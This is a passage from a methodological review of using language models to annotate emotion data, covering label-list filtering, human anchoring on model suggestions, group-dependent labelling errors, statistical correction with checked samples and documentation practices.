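The finding most transferable to emotion annotation is that a persona can shift all the labels in one direction, whichever group it names. Models already assign too much disapproval to Reddit comments, so a persona that made them choose fewer negative emotions would probably raise their scores, even if the change didn't reflect how members of that group read the comments. An emotion study should therefore compare each persona's labels with those of other groups as well as its own. If the woman persona improves agreement with men as much as with women, the improvement is general. A placebo prompt would also be a useful check.

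The direction and size of the shifts are less likely to transfer to emotion labels, because most emotional posts do not attack a particular group as some offensive comments do. The closest parallel may be the effect of gender on offensiveness ratings, where women and men hardly differed but prompting the model to answer as a woman still raised its ratings. Human emotion labels also appear to differ little by gender, so a gender persona could easily add differences that do not exist. AlDahoul and colleagues' models gave more negative reactions when answering as Black readers, which also fits the offensiveness results, but without human ratings we cannot tell how much of that gap is exaggerated.

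The scoring method only partly transfers. The earth mover's distance suits ratings of valence or arousal because they run from low to high. Emotion categories have no such order, so a researcher would have to either decide how much further anger is from joy than from annoyance, or treat every mistake as equally bad.

A direct test is feasible. Following Amin and colleagues' design, 50 women and 50 men could each label the same 120 posts, producing 12,000 labels, about 6% of the number collected for GoEmotions. The results would show whether the two groups read emotion differently enough for a persona to matter and, if so, whether any model reproduces the difference.

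## Dividing the labelling between people and models

A project can also split the labelling between people and a model. Niu and colleagues tried two ways on GoEmotions. In one, GPT-4 removed unlikely emotions from the list before people chose. In the other, it checked labels people had already given. The shorter list saved annotators time but had a modest drawback, and the case for the check is weaker than Niu and colleagues suggest.

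### Shortening the list before people choose

A long list of emotions slows annotators down, but a short one often lacks the right word. Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4 each comment with 30 emotions, the 27 of GoEmotions plus three from SemEval-2018, and told it to go through them one by one and answer "yes" unless an emotion was definitely absent. They preferred too many options to too few because an annotator can ignore an unsuitable emotion but can't choose a missing one. GPT-4 still removed more than 70% of the options, leaving fewer than nine on average.

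The researchers then compared three groups of 29 people labelling the same 482 comments. Two were the groups described earlier, which used lists of 11 and 30 emotions, and the third used GPT-4's shortened lists.

| | 11 emotions | Shortened list | 30 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per comment | 18.0 | 17.4 | 25.0 |
| Comments where the options felt restrictive | 33.5% | 13.9% | 11.6% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.72 | 6.31 | 6.17 |
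| Overlap between two annotators | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Annotators with the shortened list worked as fast as those with 11 emotions and felt almost as free as those with 30. Saving 7.6 seconds per annotation would save about 370 hours if three people labelled every comment in GoEmotions.

The overlap in the last row is the number of emotions that both annotators chose, divided by the number that at least one chose. Part of its rise comes from chance agreement, because two people picking one emotion at random would agree 11% of the time with nine options but only 3% with 30. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that overlaps from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

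GPT-4's filtering removes some correct labels. Of the emotions that at least two of three people chose from the full list, 90.2% were still on GPT-4's version. The missing tenth would matter little if it were spread evenly across emotions, but Niu and colleagues don't break it down by emotion. GPT-4 labelled many of ISEAR's anger texts as sadness, and a filter with a similar bias could repeatedly remove the same emotion. Showing annotators the full list for a random tenth of the texts would reveal such a pattern with little extra work.

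The majority labels from the shortened list had an overlap of 0.30 with those from the full list, twice the overlap for the 11-emotion group. Niu and colleagues point out that this is also higher than the 0.20 overlap between two people who both used the full list. That comparison is too favourable to the shortened list, because majority votes vary less than individual choices. A second group using the full list would show how much two majority votes differ when neither list is shortened.

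### Dropping the texts on which GPT-4 and people disagree

To check the existing labels, Niu and colleagues compared the human labels in the GoEmotions training data with GPT-4's and dropped every comment where the two had no emotion in common. That left 16,592 of 42,287 comments. They trained BERT separately on the full set, the filtered set and a random sample the size of the filtered set. They tested each version on the full test set and on a test set filtered by the same rule. Average recall in the table is recall averaged over the emotions.

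| BERT trained on | F1, all test comments | Average recall, all test comments | F1, filtered test comments | Average recall, filtered test comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42,287 comments | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.578 | 0.530 |
| The 16,592 that passed the filter | 0.442 | 0.499 | 0.620 | 0.590 |
| 16,592 chosen at random | 0.442 | 0.421 | 0.535 | 0.476 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives better performance from much less data, but BERT's F1 improved only on the filtered test comments. On the full test set, filtering lowered its F1 from 0.472 to 0.442, the same drop as when comments were deleted at random. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had almost the same F1 on the full test set whether trained on all the comments (0.434) or the filtered ones (0.436).

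Filtering raised recall on the full test set but lowered F1, so precision must have fallen. BERT therefore found more of the raters' emotions by assigning more labels. The filter may have caused this, because a comment with several labels is more likely to share one with GPT-4 and so to stay in the training data.

The filtered test set favours a model trained on filtered comments because the same rule chose both sets. Suppose GoEmotions contains many similar complaints, half of which the raters labelled annoyance and half neutral, and GPT-4 labels them all annoyance. The filter keeps only the half that the raters labelled annoyance, in both training and testing. A model trained on the filtered comments will always answer "annoyance", which is right every time on the filtered test and half the time on the full one. In the full training set the two labels are equally common for these complaints,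 so a model trained on it will be right about half the time on both tests. Filtering the training data therefore doubles the score on the filtered test, even though it corrects no labels.

Some of the dropped comments certainly had bad labels, but most probably did not. The filter removed 61% of the comments, whereas evaluators in the blind vote rated only about a quarter of the human labels on disputed GoEmotions comments inaccurate, although that sample contained more rare emotions than usual. The filter must therefore also remove many comments that people can reasonably read in more than one way. It will tend to keep comments labelled as gratitude and drop those labelled as approval or realization, on which models and raters seldom agree. It also drops comments that raters labelled neutral whenever GPT-4 assigns them an emotion. The remaining comments give a classifier few examples of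 the ambiguous remarks it will have to classify in use.

A fairer test would use labels that GPT-4 had no part in selecting and that people had checked carefully. The paper describes such a test set, with labels that several annotators settled by discussion, but the results table has no scores for that set.

Disagreement over a label is a better reason to reread the text than to delete it. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) combined the answers of several models and prompts to flag possible errors, and experts then relabelled the texts. The more confident the models were in a different label, the more often the original was wrong. Where they were most confident, their labels matched the experts' better than the original labels did. The study didn't test emotion labels, on which experts may disagree, but the method would suit GoEmotions. One person would need about 180 hours to relabel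 all 25,695 dropped comments, and sorting them by the models' confidence in a different label would put the most likely errors first.

### Time, cost and repeated runs

*What About Emotions?* measured the cost of having people and models label the same 1,112 sentences from app reviews. The available labels were eight emotions, "neutral" and "reject" (for unreadable text). Three of the five researchers labelled each sentence, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. Three models were given the same guidelines, and each labelled the whole set three times.

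| | Time for all sentences | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 427 minutes | €268.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 minutes | €0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 32 minutes | €1.15 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 25 minutes | €0.83 |

One person took about seven hours to do the labelling, and the slowest model took about one hour. But these figures leave out the time spent writing the guidelines, which the researchers revised over several rounds of labelling and discussion. The models needed those guidelines too, and nobody could have scored the models without the human labels.

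Such fixed costs make models less attractive for small projects. Liyanarachchi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment*, designed a system that sends difficult lyrics to people and the rest to models. They estimate that the system takes more time to set up than it saves for projects under 1,000 lines, breaks even between 1,000 and 10,000, and cuts labour costs by about 70% above 10,000, with people labelling 26% of the lines.

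Their estimate of A$87,500 for labelling 42,000 lines entirely by hand looks too high. At their rates of 120 lines and A$25 an hour, it would cost A$8,750 for one person to label every line and A$26,250 for three. The published figure would pay for ten people to each label every line, but the plan was for three per song.

The system also assigns many lines wrongly. Its best version chose correctly between a person and a model for 67% of 91 test lines, and it gave models just over half of the lines better suited to a person. The researchers decided which was better mainly by closeness to a weighted average of all the ratings. The system might do worse on new lyrics, because one of its inputs is how much the human annotators disagreed about a line, which nobody knows until people have labelled it.

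Models are at least consistent across runs. In the app-review study, two runs of the same model at temperature zero always had a kappa of at least 0.87. Two people agreed at 0.69 on average, and models agreed with people at 0.56 to 0.62. Rerunning a model helps little because it can repeat its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Combining three runs of GPT-4o raised its F1 from 0.666 to 0.671, and combining all three models gave 0.687.

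Accuracy varied widely by emotion. The human annotators' scores in the table are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the correct label.

| | Sentences | Models' precision | Models' recall | Models' F1 | One person's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | 182 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Sadness | 303 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Joy | 372 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
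| Trust | 151 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Anger | 27 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Disgust | 49 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Fear | 24 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Surprise | 54 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Anticipation was easy to label partly because the guidelines count feature requests, such as "I would love a barcode scanner to be included," as examples of it. The scores for anger and fear are based on few sentences, and newer models may do better.

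A project could use a table like this to divide the work by emotion, but the right check depends on the kind of error. The models used anger too often, so a person could review the 48 or so sentences the models labelled as anger and remove the wrong labels. That wouldn't work for fear, because the models missed 16 of the 24 fearful sentences, and a person who reviewed only the models' fear labels would never see those.

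### Comparing emotions instead of scoring them

Researchers can send uncertain texts to people only if the model's scores reflect how uncertain each label is. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, people chose about 70% of the labels that the model scored at 0.7. Models often give poorly calibrated scores when asked for a number directly.

In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees a small group of items and picks the highest and the lowest instead of giving each one a number. With four items, these two picks settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, had GPT-3.5 pick the most and least intense of four tweets for a given emotion. They scored each tweet by subtracting its "least" picks from its "most" picks and dividing by the number of times it appeared. These scores correlated at 0.78 with human ones,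 compared with 0.66 for the best rating scale, but the human scores also came from best-worst scaling. On headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100, a rating-scale prompt matched the human ratings slightly better than best-worst scaling did (0.73 against 0.69).

*Training-Free Text Emotion Tagging via LLM-Based Best-Worst Scaling* (Christ and Amiriparian, 2026) compares emotions for one text instead of texts for one emotion. For each GoEmotions comment, the model receives 24 small groups of emotions, each including neutral, and picks the most and least likely emotion from each. The most likely emotion counts as beating all the others in its group, and the least likely counts as losing to all the others.

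A program turns these wins into scores by simulating 100 annotators. Each one starts at a random emotion and either stops there or moves to an emotion that beat it. If w is the share of an emotion's rivals that it beat, the chance of stopping is:

w / (w + the sum of w for all the emotions that beat it)

The emotion where the simulated annotator stops becomes a label. The program may then remove that emotion and start again to add another label. An emotion's final score is the share of simulated annotators whose labels include it.

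Suppose amusement beat annoyance and neutral, and annoyance beat neutral. Then w is 1 for amusement, 0.5 for annoyance and 0 for neutral. An annotator who starts at annoyance stops there with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and otherwise moves to amusement. Over all starting points, 85% of first labels are amusement and 15% are annoyance. With second labels included, the expected scores are 0.98 for amusement, 0.27 for annoyance and 0 for neutral.

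Counting "best" and "worst" picks would put annoyance at 0.5, halfway between the other two. With 28 labels, counting gives middling scores to many emotions that hardly any annotator would choose, which explains its poor calibration in the next table. Calibration error in that table is the average gap between the scores and how often people chose the label. The study used the open model OLMo-2 32B and a sample of 5,000 comments with more multi-label texts than usual.

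| | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-worst scaling with simulated annotators | 0.060 | 0.362 |
| Best-worst scaling with plain counts | 0.441 | 0.159 |
| Direct scores, all emotions in one prompt | 0.092 | 0.323 |
| Direct scores, one emotion per prompt | 0.212 | 0.244 |

Scores can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If 1% of comments express grief, giving every comment a grief score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which comments express it. When Christ and Amiriparian allowed each simulated annotator only one label, the calibration error fell to 0.035, but F1 also fell, to 0.140.

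The advantage over asking directly for all the scores is fairly small. Adjusting those direct scores with 200 human-labelled comments lowered their calibration error to 0.074 and raised their F1 to 0.330. With the 13-billion-parameter model, best-worst scaling was still better calibrated, but asking about one emotion at a time gave a higher F1 (0.314 against 0.255). Christ and Amiriparian also grouped the emotions by valence and arousal, but random groups worked about as well, so other users can skip this step.

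Answering 24 short questions per comment took about as much computing time as producing all 28 scores at once. A small classifier trained on the resulting scores reached an F1 of 0.335, compared with at most 0.214 for any other set of model scores and 0.438 for human labels. Christ and Amiriparian recommend using model labels only alongside human ones, or where human labels are hard to get.

### People tend to accept the labels they see

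In many projects a model drafts the labels and a person corrects them. The person may approve a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In *An LLM-Assisted Toolkit for Inspectable Multimodal Emotion Data Annotation*, Kuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built software in which GPT-5.2 describes emotional moments in virtual-reality recordings and analysts edit the descriptions. The team has not yet tested the software with users.

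Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, warn that annotators may adopt a model's label uncritically. The warning rests on an experiment in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), in which participants judged whether one sentence follows from another, or which side of an issue a text takes. Some saw no suggestion, some saw a model's label, and others saw the label with the model's explanation. According to a summary by Megagon Labs, the research lab behind the study, correct suggestions improved participants' accuracy and wrong ones reduced it. Adding an explanation to a wrong label made no difference.

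Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model to find which of the first model's labels were probably wrong, so that people could redo only those. It found them better than a measure based on the first model's own confidence. But the suggested label is most often wrong on the texts it selects, so showing people that label would do the most harm there.

The effect can be large when several answers are plausible, as they often are with emotions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers assigned themes such as "Stress, Fear, & Uncertainty" to quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about Covid-19. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other annotators saw those labels, the majority chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling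 people that the suggestions came from AI did not stop this.

These annotators failed the attention checks no more often than people without suggestions, so carelessness alone does not explain their labels. They also felt more confident. Some of GPT-4's labels may also have been good ones that people would otherwise have overlooked. But the theme "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19, and an analyst would infer very different motives from those labels.

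GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was scored against the labels it had influenced. For "Stress, Fear, & Uncertainty", the theme closest to an emotion label, F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.88. Testing a model on labels that people made by correcting its drafts will therefore overstate its performance.

Suggestions didn't save time in this experiment either. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, annotators took about 50% longer to label emotions and sentiment from scratch than to check a model's labels, but this is weak evidence that checking saves time because the comparison used only two people and 40 texts.

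GPT-4's shortened list of emotions is a milder kind of suggestion, because it leaves several options and doesn't mark any as correct. If annotators need to see a model's label, they can see it after making their own first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from what they say, uses this order. The model still detected details that annotators had missed, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. An emotion project that works this way should save both the annotators' first labels and any revisions, so that it can test the model against labels the model did not influence.

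## Errors that model labels pass on to datasets and analyses

Researchers usually collect emotion labels to count them. They might compare the share of sad posts by women and by men, or track anger from week to week. Such a comparison can be correct even when many individual labels are wrong, as long as the model makes the same errors in both groups. When the errors differ by group, the counts can show a difference that doesn't exist.

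### How errors shrink or create a difference

Suppose a model finds 80% of sad posts and also labels 10% of all other posts as sad. If 30% of women's posts and 20% of men's are really sad, the model's rates are:

women: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31%

men: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24%

The gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 7. Errors of this kind can't create a gap where none exists, because two groups with the same true rate would also get the same rate from the model, apart from chance. Labelling more posts makes up for the statistical power lost when the gap shrinks.

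Suppose that 23% of posts in each group are sad, and the model detects 80% of women's sad posts but only 60% of men's. If it also mislabels 10% of each group's other posts as sad, it will label 26.1% of women's posts and 21.5% of men's posts as sad. Labelling more posts would make this false gap look more certain without reducing it.

A model can also create a gap between groups even if it treats them the same way. GPT-4 labelled about a quarter of ISEAR's anger texts as sadness. If 40% of one group's posts are angry and 20% of another's are, that error rate would mislabel 10% of the first group's posts as sadness and 5% of the second's.

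### Posts by men and women on TalkLife

Smirnov and colleagues measured how errors differ by gender on TalkLife, a social media platform where people share emotional experiences and tag each post with their mood. They ran 18 programs on 1.7 million posts, each with one of 16 mood tags, from about 147,000 users who had given their gender as male or female. The programs were three dictionary methods that score the words in a text, six trained classifiers, and nine open-weight language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

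The researchers reduced every mood tag and every program's label to positive, negative or neutral. A program therefore made an error on a post tagged "furious" only if it called the post positive or neutral. Mistaking anger for sadness did not count as an error, which made the test easy.

The programs made more errors on men's posts than on women's. Smirnov and colleagues preregistered their analysis of the dictionaries and trained classifiers. These programs gave men's posts the opposite sentiment significantly more often in all 18 comparisons by sentiment, 43 of 45 by emotion and 115 of 144 by mood tag. No comparison found significantly more of these errors on women's posts. The researchers later added an exploratory test of nine language models, and all nine had higher error rates for men.

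Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how large a false difference the errors could produce. If the error rate is e for women and e + Δ for men, and both groups express an emotion equally often, women will appear to express it more often by a proportion k:

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

For example, a program that is right on 70% of women's sad posts and 63% of men's has k = 0.70/0.63 − 1, or 11%. Across programs and mood tags, k was above 10% in 48% of cases and as high as 50%. It averaged 24% for "excited", 17% for "furious", 9% for "sad" and 5% for "angry".

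These figures are close to a worst case, because k compares an all-female group with an all-male one. If the share of women in a sample fell from 60% to 40%, the program in the example would show a false drop of only about 2%, and the average k for "excited" would produce a drop of about 4%. Smirnov and colleagues mention earlier research that found a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died. A change in who was posting could explain very little of that rise. However, a study that directly compares men with women faces the full bias.

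The formula also leaves out positive posts that a program wrongly counts as negative. The programs make this error more often with men's posts than with women's too, which offsets part of the shortfall in men's negative total.

Smirnov and colleagues suspected that human annotators misread men's posts and that classifiers learned this from their labels. To test this, they reanalysed the 1,001 English event descriptions for which Troiano had asked five readers to guess a hidden emotion. The readers' most common answer was wrong for 23.4% of the men's descriptions and 18.2% of the women's (p = 0.047). This is consistent with their suspicion, but also with the simpler explanation that men's texts contain fewer clues. The dictionary results favour the simpler explanation, because a dictionary isn't trained on human labels of men's posts. If the clues are missing, better training labels won't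 supply them. Men may also choose their mood tags less carefully.

None of the programs were given the author's gender. Leaving gender out of a prompt avoids the stereotyped answers that personas produce, but it doesn't make the errors equal across genders.

### Correcting the rates with a checked sample

Researchers can estimate a model's errors by having people label a random sample of posts from each group. In the following invented example, a model labels 20,000 posts by women and 20,000 by men, and people check 300 from each group.

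| Share of posts labelled sad | Women | Men | Gap in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all posts | 30% | 20% | 10 ± 0.8 |
| Model, checked posts | 31% | 19% | – |
| People, checked posts | 24% | 22% | 2 ± 6.7 |
| Corrected | 23% | 23% | 0 ± 6.1 |

The correction adds the difference between people and model on the checked posts to the model's rate for all posts:

women: 30 + (24 − 31) = 23%

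men: 20 + (22 − 19) = 23%

The apparent gap disappears, but the true gap could plausibly be as large as 6 points in either direction. The check therefore rules out the model's 10-point gap but doesn't establish that women and men are equally sad. The margins assume that every post has a different author, and they depend on how often people and the model disagree. Among the women's checked posts, 12% were labeled "sad" only by the model and 5% only by people. For men, the figures are 5% and 8%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,800 checked posts per group.

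The 600 human labels alone give a margin of error of 6.7 points, and adding the 40,000 model labels through the correction reduces it only to 6.1. Choosing the best weight for the model labels, instead of counting them in full, would reduce it to about 5.4. A model whose labels matched the human labels more often would reduce the margin more.

This correction is called prediction-powered inference. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) explains that it gives valid results even when the model's labels are poor. But the checked posts must be a random sample. If researchers check mainly the posts that look difficult, they must weight each checked post by 1 divided by its probability of selection.

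The correction fixes the group's rate but doesn't show which posts have the wrong label, so it doesn't improve a dataset's individual labels. It also treats the human labels as correct. If readers miss more sadness in men's posts, as Troiano's readers may have done, the corrected rates will contain the same bias. A study of what the posts' writers felt needs the writers' own labels for the checked sample.

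### Sending annotators where the model is worst

A random sample may contain very few people from a small group. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to solve this by collecting more human ratings from the groups that a model represents worst. They grouped the readers of the texts, not the writers, and aimed to estimate each group's average rating.

The method starts with model ratings for every text and a small random set of human ratings. The researchers train a separate program to predict the model's error from each annotator's demographics. They then collect human ratings in batches, favouring annotators for whom the predicted error is large, and update the predictions after each batch. They weight each rating by one over its chance of selection, so that the favoured groups don't distort the result.

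Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on ratings of politeness in emails and offensiveness in Reddit comments, with 1,000 human ratings for each task. They ran 20 trials, each using 200 of these ratings. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates for GPT-5.2 were from the average of all the group's ratings.

| | Politeness, all ages | Politeness, 50 and over | Offensiveness, all ages | Offensiveness, 50 and over |
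|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.5 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples | 7.5 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Corrected, random sample | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, directed sample | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Correction helped a lot with offensiveness, where GPT-5.2's own ratings were far off, but little with politeness. Directing the ratings towards older annotators improved results for them slightly further, but the average error across age groups rose on both tasks. On offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points.

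That group supplied almost as many ratings as before (85 instead of 87), so a smaller sample can't be the main reason. The main reason is probably the unequal weights, because a few heavily weighted ratings can change an average a lot. The gain for older people is also uncertain. On politeness, it came from about three extra ratings per trial.

Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to improve estimates for particular groups, not as a better choice overall. In their simulations, it did better than random sampling once people labelled at least 20% of the items. Few projects that use a model to save money can afford that much human labelling. When the groups are known in advance, it is simpler to check a fixed number of posts from each, as in the sadness example.

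### Whether a model can stand in for an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to check before a project starts whether a model's labels are good enough. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. It takes each annotator in turn and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the remaining annotators.

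Suppose two annotators label a comment annoyance, a third labels it amusement, and the model chooses annoyance. When the third annotator is left out, the model wins because it agrees with both remaining annotators, while the third agrees with neither. When the first annotator is left out, the model and the first annotator tie because each agrees with one of the remaining two.

The test compares the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as the annotator with the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count in both. The model beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction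 for running several tests.

The allowance can decide the outcome. If the annotator does better on 20 of 100 texts, the model does better on 15, and they tie on 65, the annotator's share is 0.85 and the model's is 0.80, since ties count for both. With these results, the model loses if the annotator is a crowdworker but wins if the annotator is an expert, because the allowance differs.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, none of which has emotion categories. The two closest cover sentiment in restaurant reviews and how well chatbots give emotional support to queer teenagers. Without examples in the prompt, five of six models passed on the restaurant reviews, but only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed on emotional support.

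*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, adapts the test to datasets where different people label different texts. The adapted test repeatedly draws three human labels per text and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. Two of the paper's 20 datasets involve emotion.

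One of these datasets contains photographs of faces with eight possible labels. Agreement among people, corrected for chance, was 0.51. Replacing one person's label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.54, while using any of the five open-weight models lowered it to between 0.28 and 0.42, well beyond the permitted loss of about 0.05. The other dataset contains texts rated for the intensity of loneliness, and no model passed. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.90, but it was never higher than 0.69 when a model's rating was added. The same three people rated every text, so they may have shared conventions that the models had not been given.

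Across all 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with the standard prompt and 47% with the best of up to five prompts. The second figure is inflated because each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass.

Nobody seems to have run either test on GoEmotions, and for some of its emotions the result would mean little. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree. In Demszky and colleagues' figures, agreement is below 0.2 for annoyance, approval, realization and nervousness.

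Even if a model passes the test, an analysis that uses its labels can still be wrong. In the invented example, the model and the people disagree on 17% of women's posts and 13% of men's. Two people could easily disagree that often about sadness, so the model might well pass even though it creates a false gap of 10 points. The test measures how often a model disagrees with the annotators, not whether the disagreements go in a different direction for each group. Running the test separately on women's and men's posts would not solve this, and neither version can detect an error that models share with people.

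Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest possible score on the original test by always giving the majority label, so a high score doesn't show whether the model can reproduce disagreement among annotators.

Omar and colleagues suggest testing a model against each group of annotators when a project needs to represent them all. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, but only narrowly, and with 13 tests per model some failures are likely by chance.

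### When the choice of model or prompt decides the result

A researcher can get different results by changing the model or prompt used to label the data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured this effect on annotation tasks that include GoEmotions. In 94.4% of cases where there was no true difference between two groups, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

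The 94% figure describes what a determined researcher could find, not how often an honest one goes wrong. Even if each test had only a 5% risk of a false positive, 56 independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one. But a researcher can also arrive at a false positive without any dishonesty, by adjusting a prompt until the results look sensible and reporting only the last version.

The study recommends registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. It also found that larger models carried less risk, but size is not a reliable safeguard. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, most of them now outdated, on hate speech and found that some smaller models were more consistent than larger ones. Small changes in the instructions also changed the labels.

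Combining labels from several models removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes they share. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025) merged labels from Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude to study which emotions dominate when students work with an AI tutor. If all three models mislabel a terse student as frustrated, the merged label will be wrong too, and the error will carry into the study's finding. Checking a sample of the labels against human labels would reveal such errors. Using that sample to correct each prompt's errors separately would also bring results from different prompts closer together.

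### Classifiers trained on model labels

Many projects use a large model to label training data for a smaller, cheaper classifier. The classifier can partly correct for random mistakes in those labels. If the large model mislabels one in five thank-you messages at random, the other four are still labeled as gratitude, and the classifier learns to choose that label. But if the large model always labels a certain kind of angry post as sad, the classifier learns to make the same mistake. It will still score well when tested on more of the large model's labels, because those labels contain the same error.

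Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the *Friends* dialogue, which left almost half as many anger lines as before. A classifier trained on the new labels will probably predict anger less often, and its users may never learn that GPT-4o caused the change.

*Contrastive Distillation of Emotion Knowledge from LLMs for Zero-Shot Emotion Recognition* (2025) trained one small model on GPT-4's labels and an identical one on human labels for the same texts. The human-trained model did better on GoEmotions, as expected, and also on the eight SemEval-2018 emotions that appear in GoEmotions. For emotions missing from its training labels, the human-trained model's macro F1 dropped to 0.161 on SemEval-2018 and 0.215 on ISEAR. GPT-4's labels may therefore help mainly by covering more emotions rather than by being more accurate.

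The evidence on empathy also slightly favours model labels. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, researchers added training data with either human or model labels, and model labels gave better results in 12 of 18 comparisons. This is weak support, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 18 tosses about 12% of the time.

Errors can also pass through several stages. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* studies how language models process emotional text, but its passages had no emotion labels. The researchers therefore trained eight classifiers on about 324,000 examples from existing datasets and used the combined predictions as labels. Any finding about "angry" passages depends on how the earlier annotators used the word, how well the classifiers learned it, and whether what they learned carries over to a new kind of text. The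 classifiers' overall accuracy was a poor guide to these problems. It was higher when sarcasm was one of the labels because the data contained so many sarcastic examples.

### What the documentation should record

Thomas and colleagues, who write about data for educational AI, cite a review in which 51.5% of articles on AI in higher education gave no measure of annotator agreement or coding procedure. They also criticise papers that say only that annotators discussed their disagreements until agreement was high enough. Readers can't tell whether the annotators clarified the categories or someone gave way under pressure. Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to report the annotators' expertise, how the instructions developed and how disagreements were settled.

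Model labels call for more detail. For an emotion dataset, the documentation should record:

- whose emotion the labels describe, with the full instructions that people and models received;
- the model's exact version, the date, the settings and the complete prompt, including the list of emotions (as Niu and colleagues point out, even small changes to that list can change the labels people give);
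- the other models and prompts the team tried, and their results;
- the individual labels from every person and every run, before any voting or filtering, along with the texts that the model refused to label;
- how the team chose the texts that people checked, and each text's chance of selection;
- who the checkers were, and whether they saw the model's label before choosing their own;
- how often the model and the checkers disagreed, and in which direction, for each emotion and each group of authors.

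Totals are enough for the last item, so it doesn't require publishing personal data about authors. In the invented example, the totals for the women's sample are 57 posts that both the model and the checkers called sad, 36 that only the model did, 15 that only the checkers did, and 192 that neither did. With the same four numbers for men, anyone who uses the dataset later can correct the gap and calculate its margin of error.
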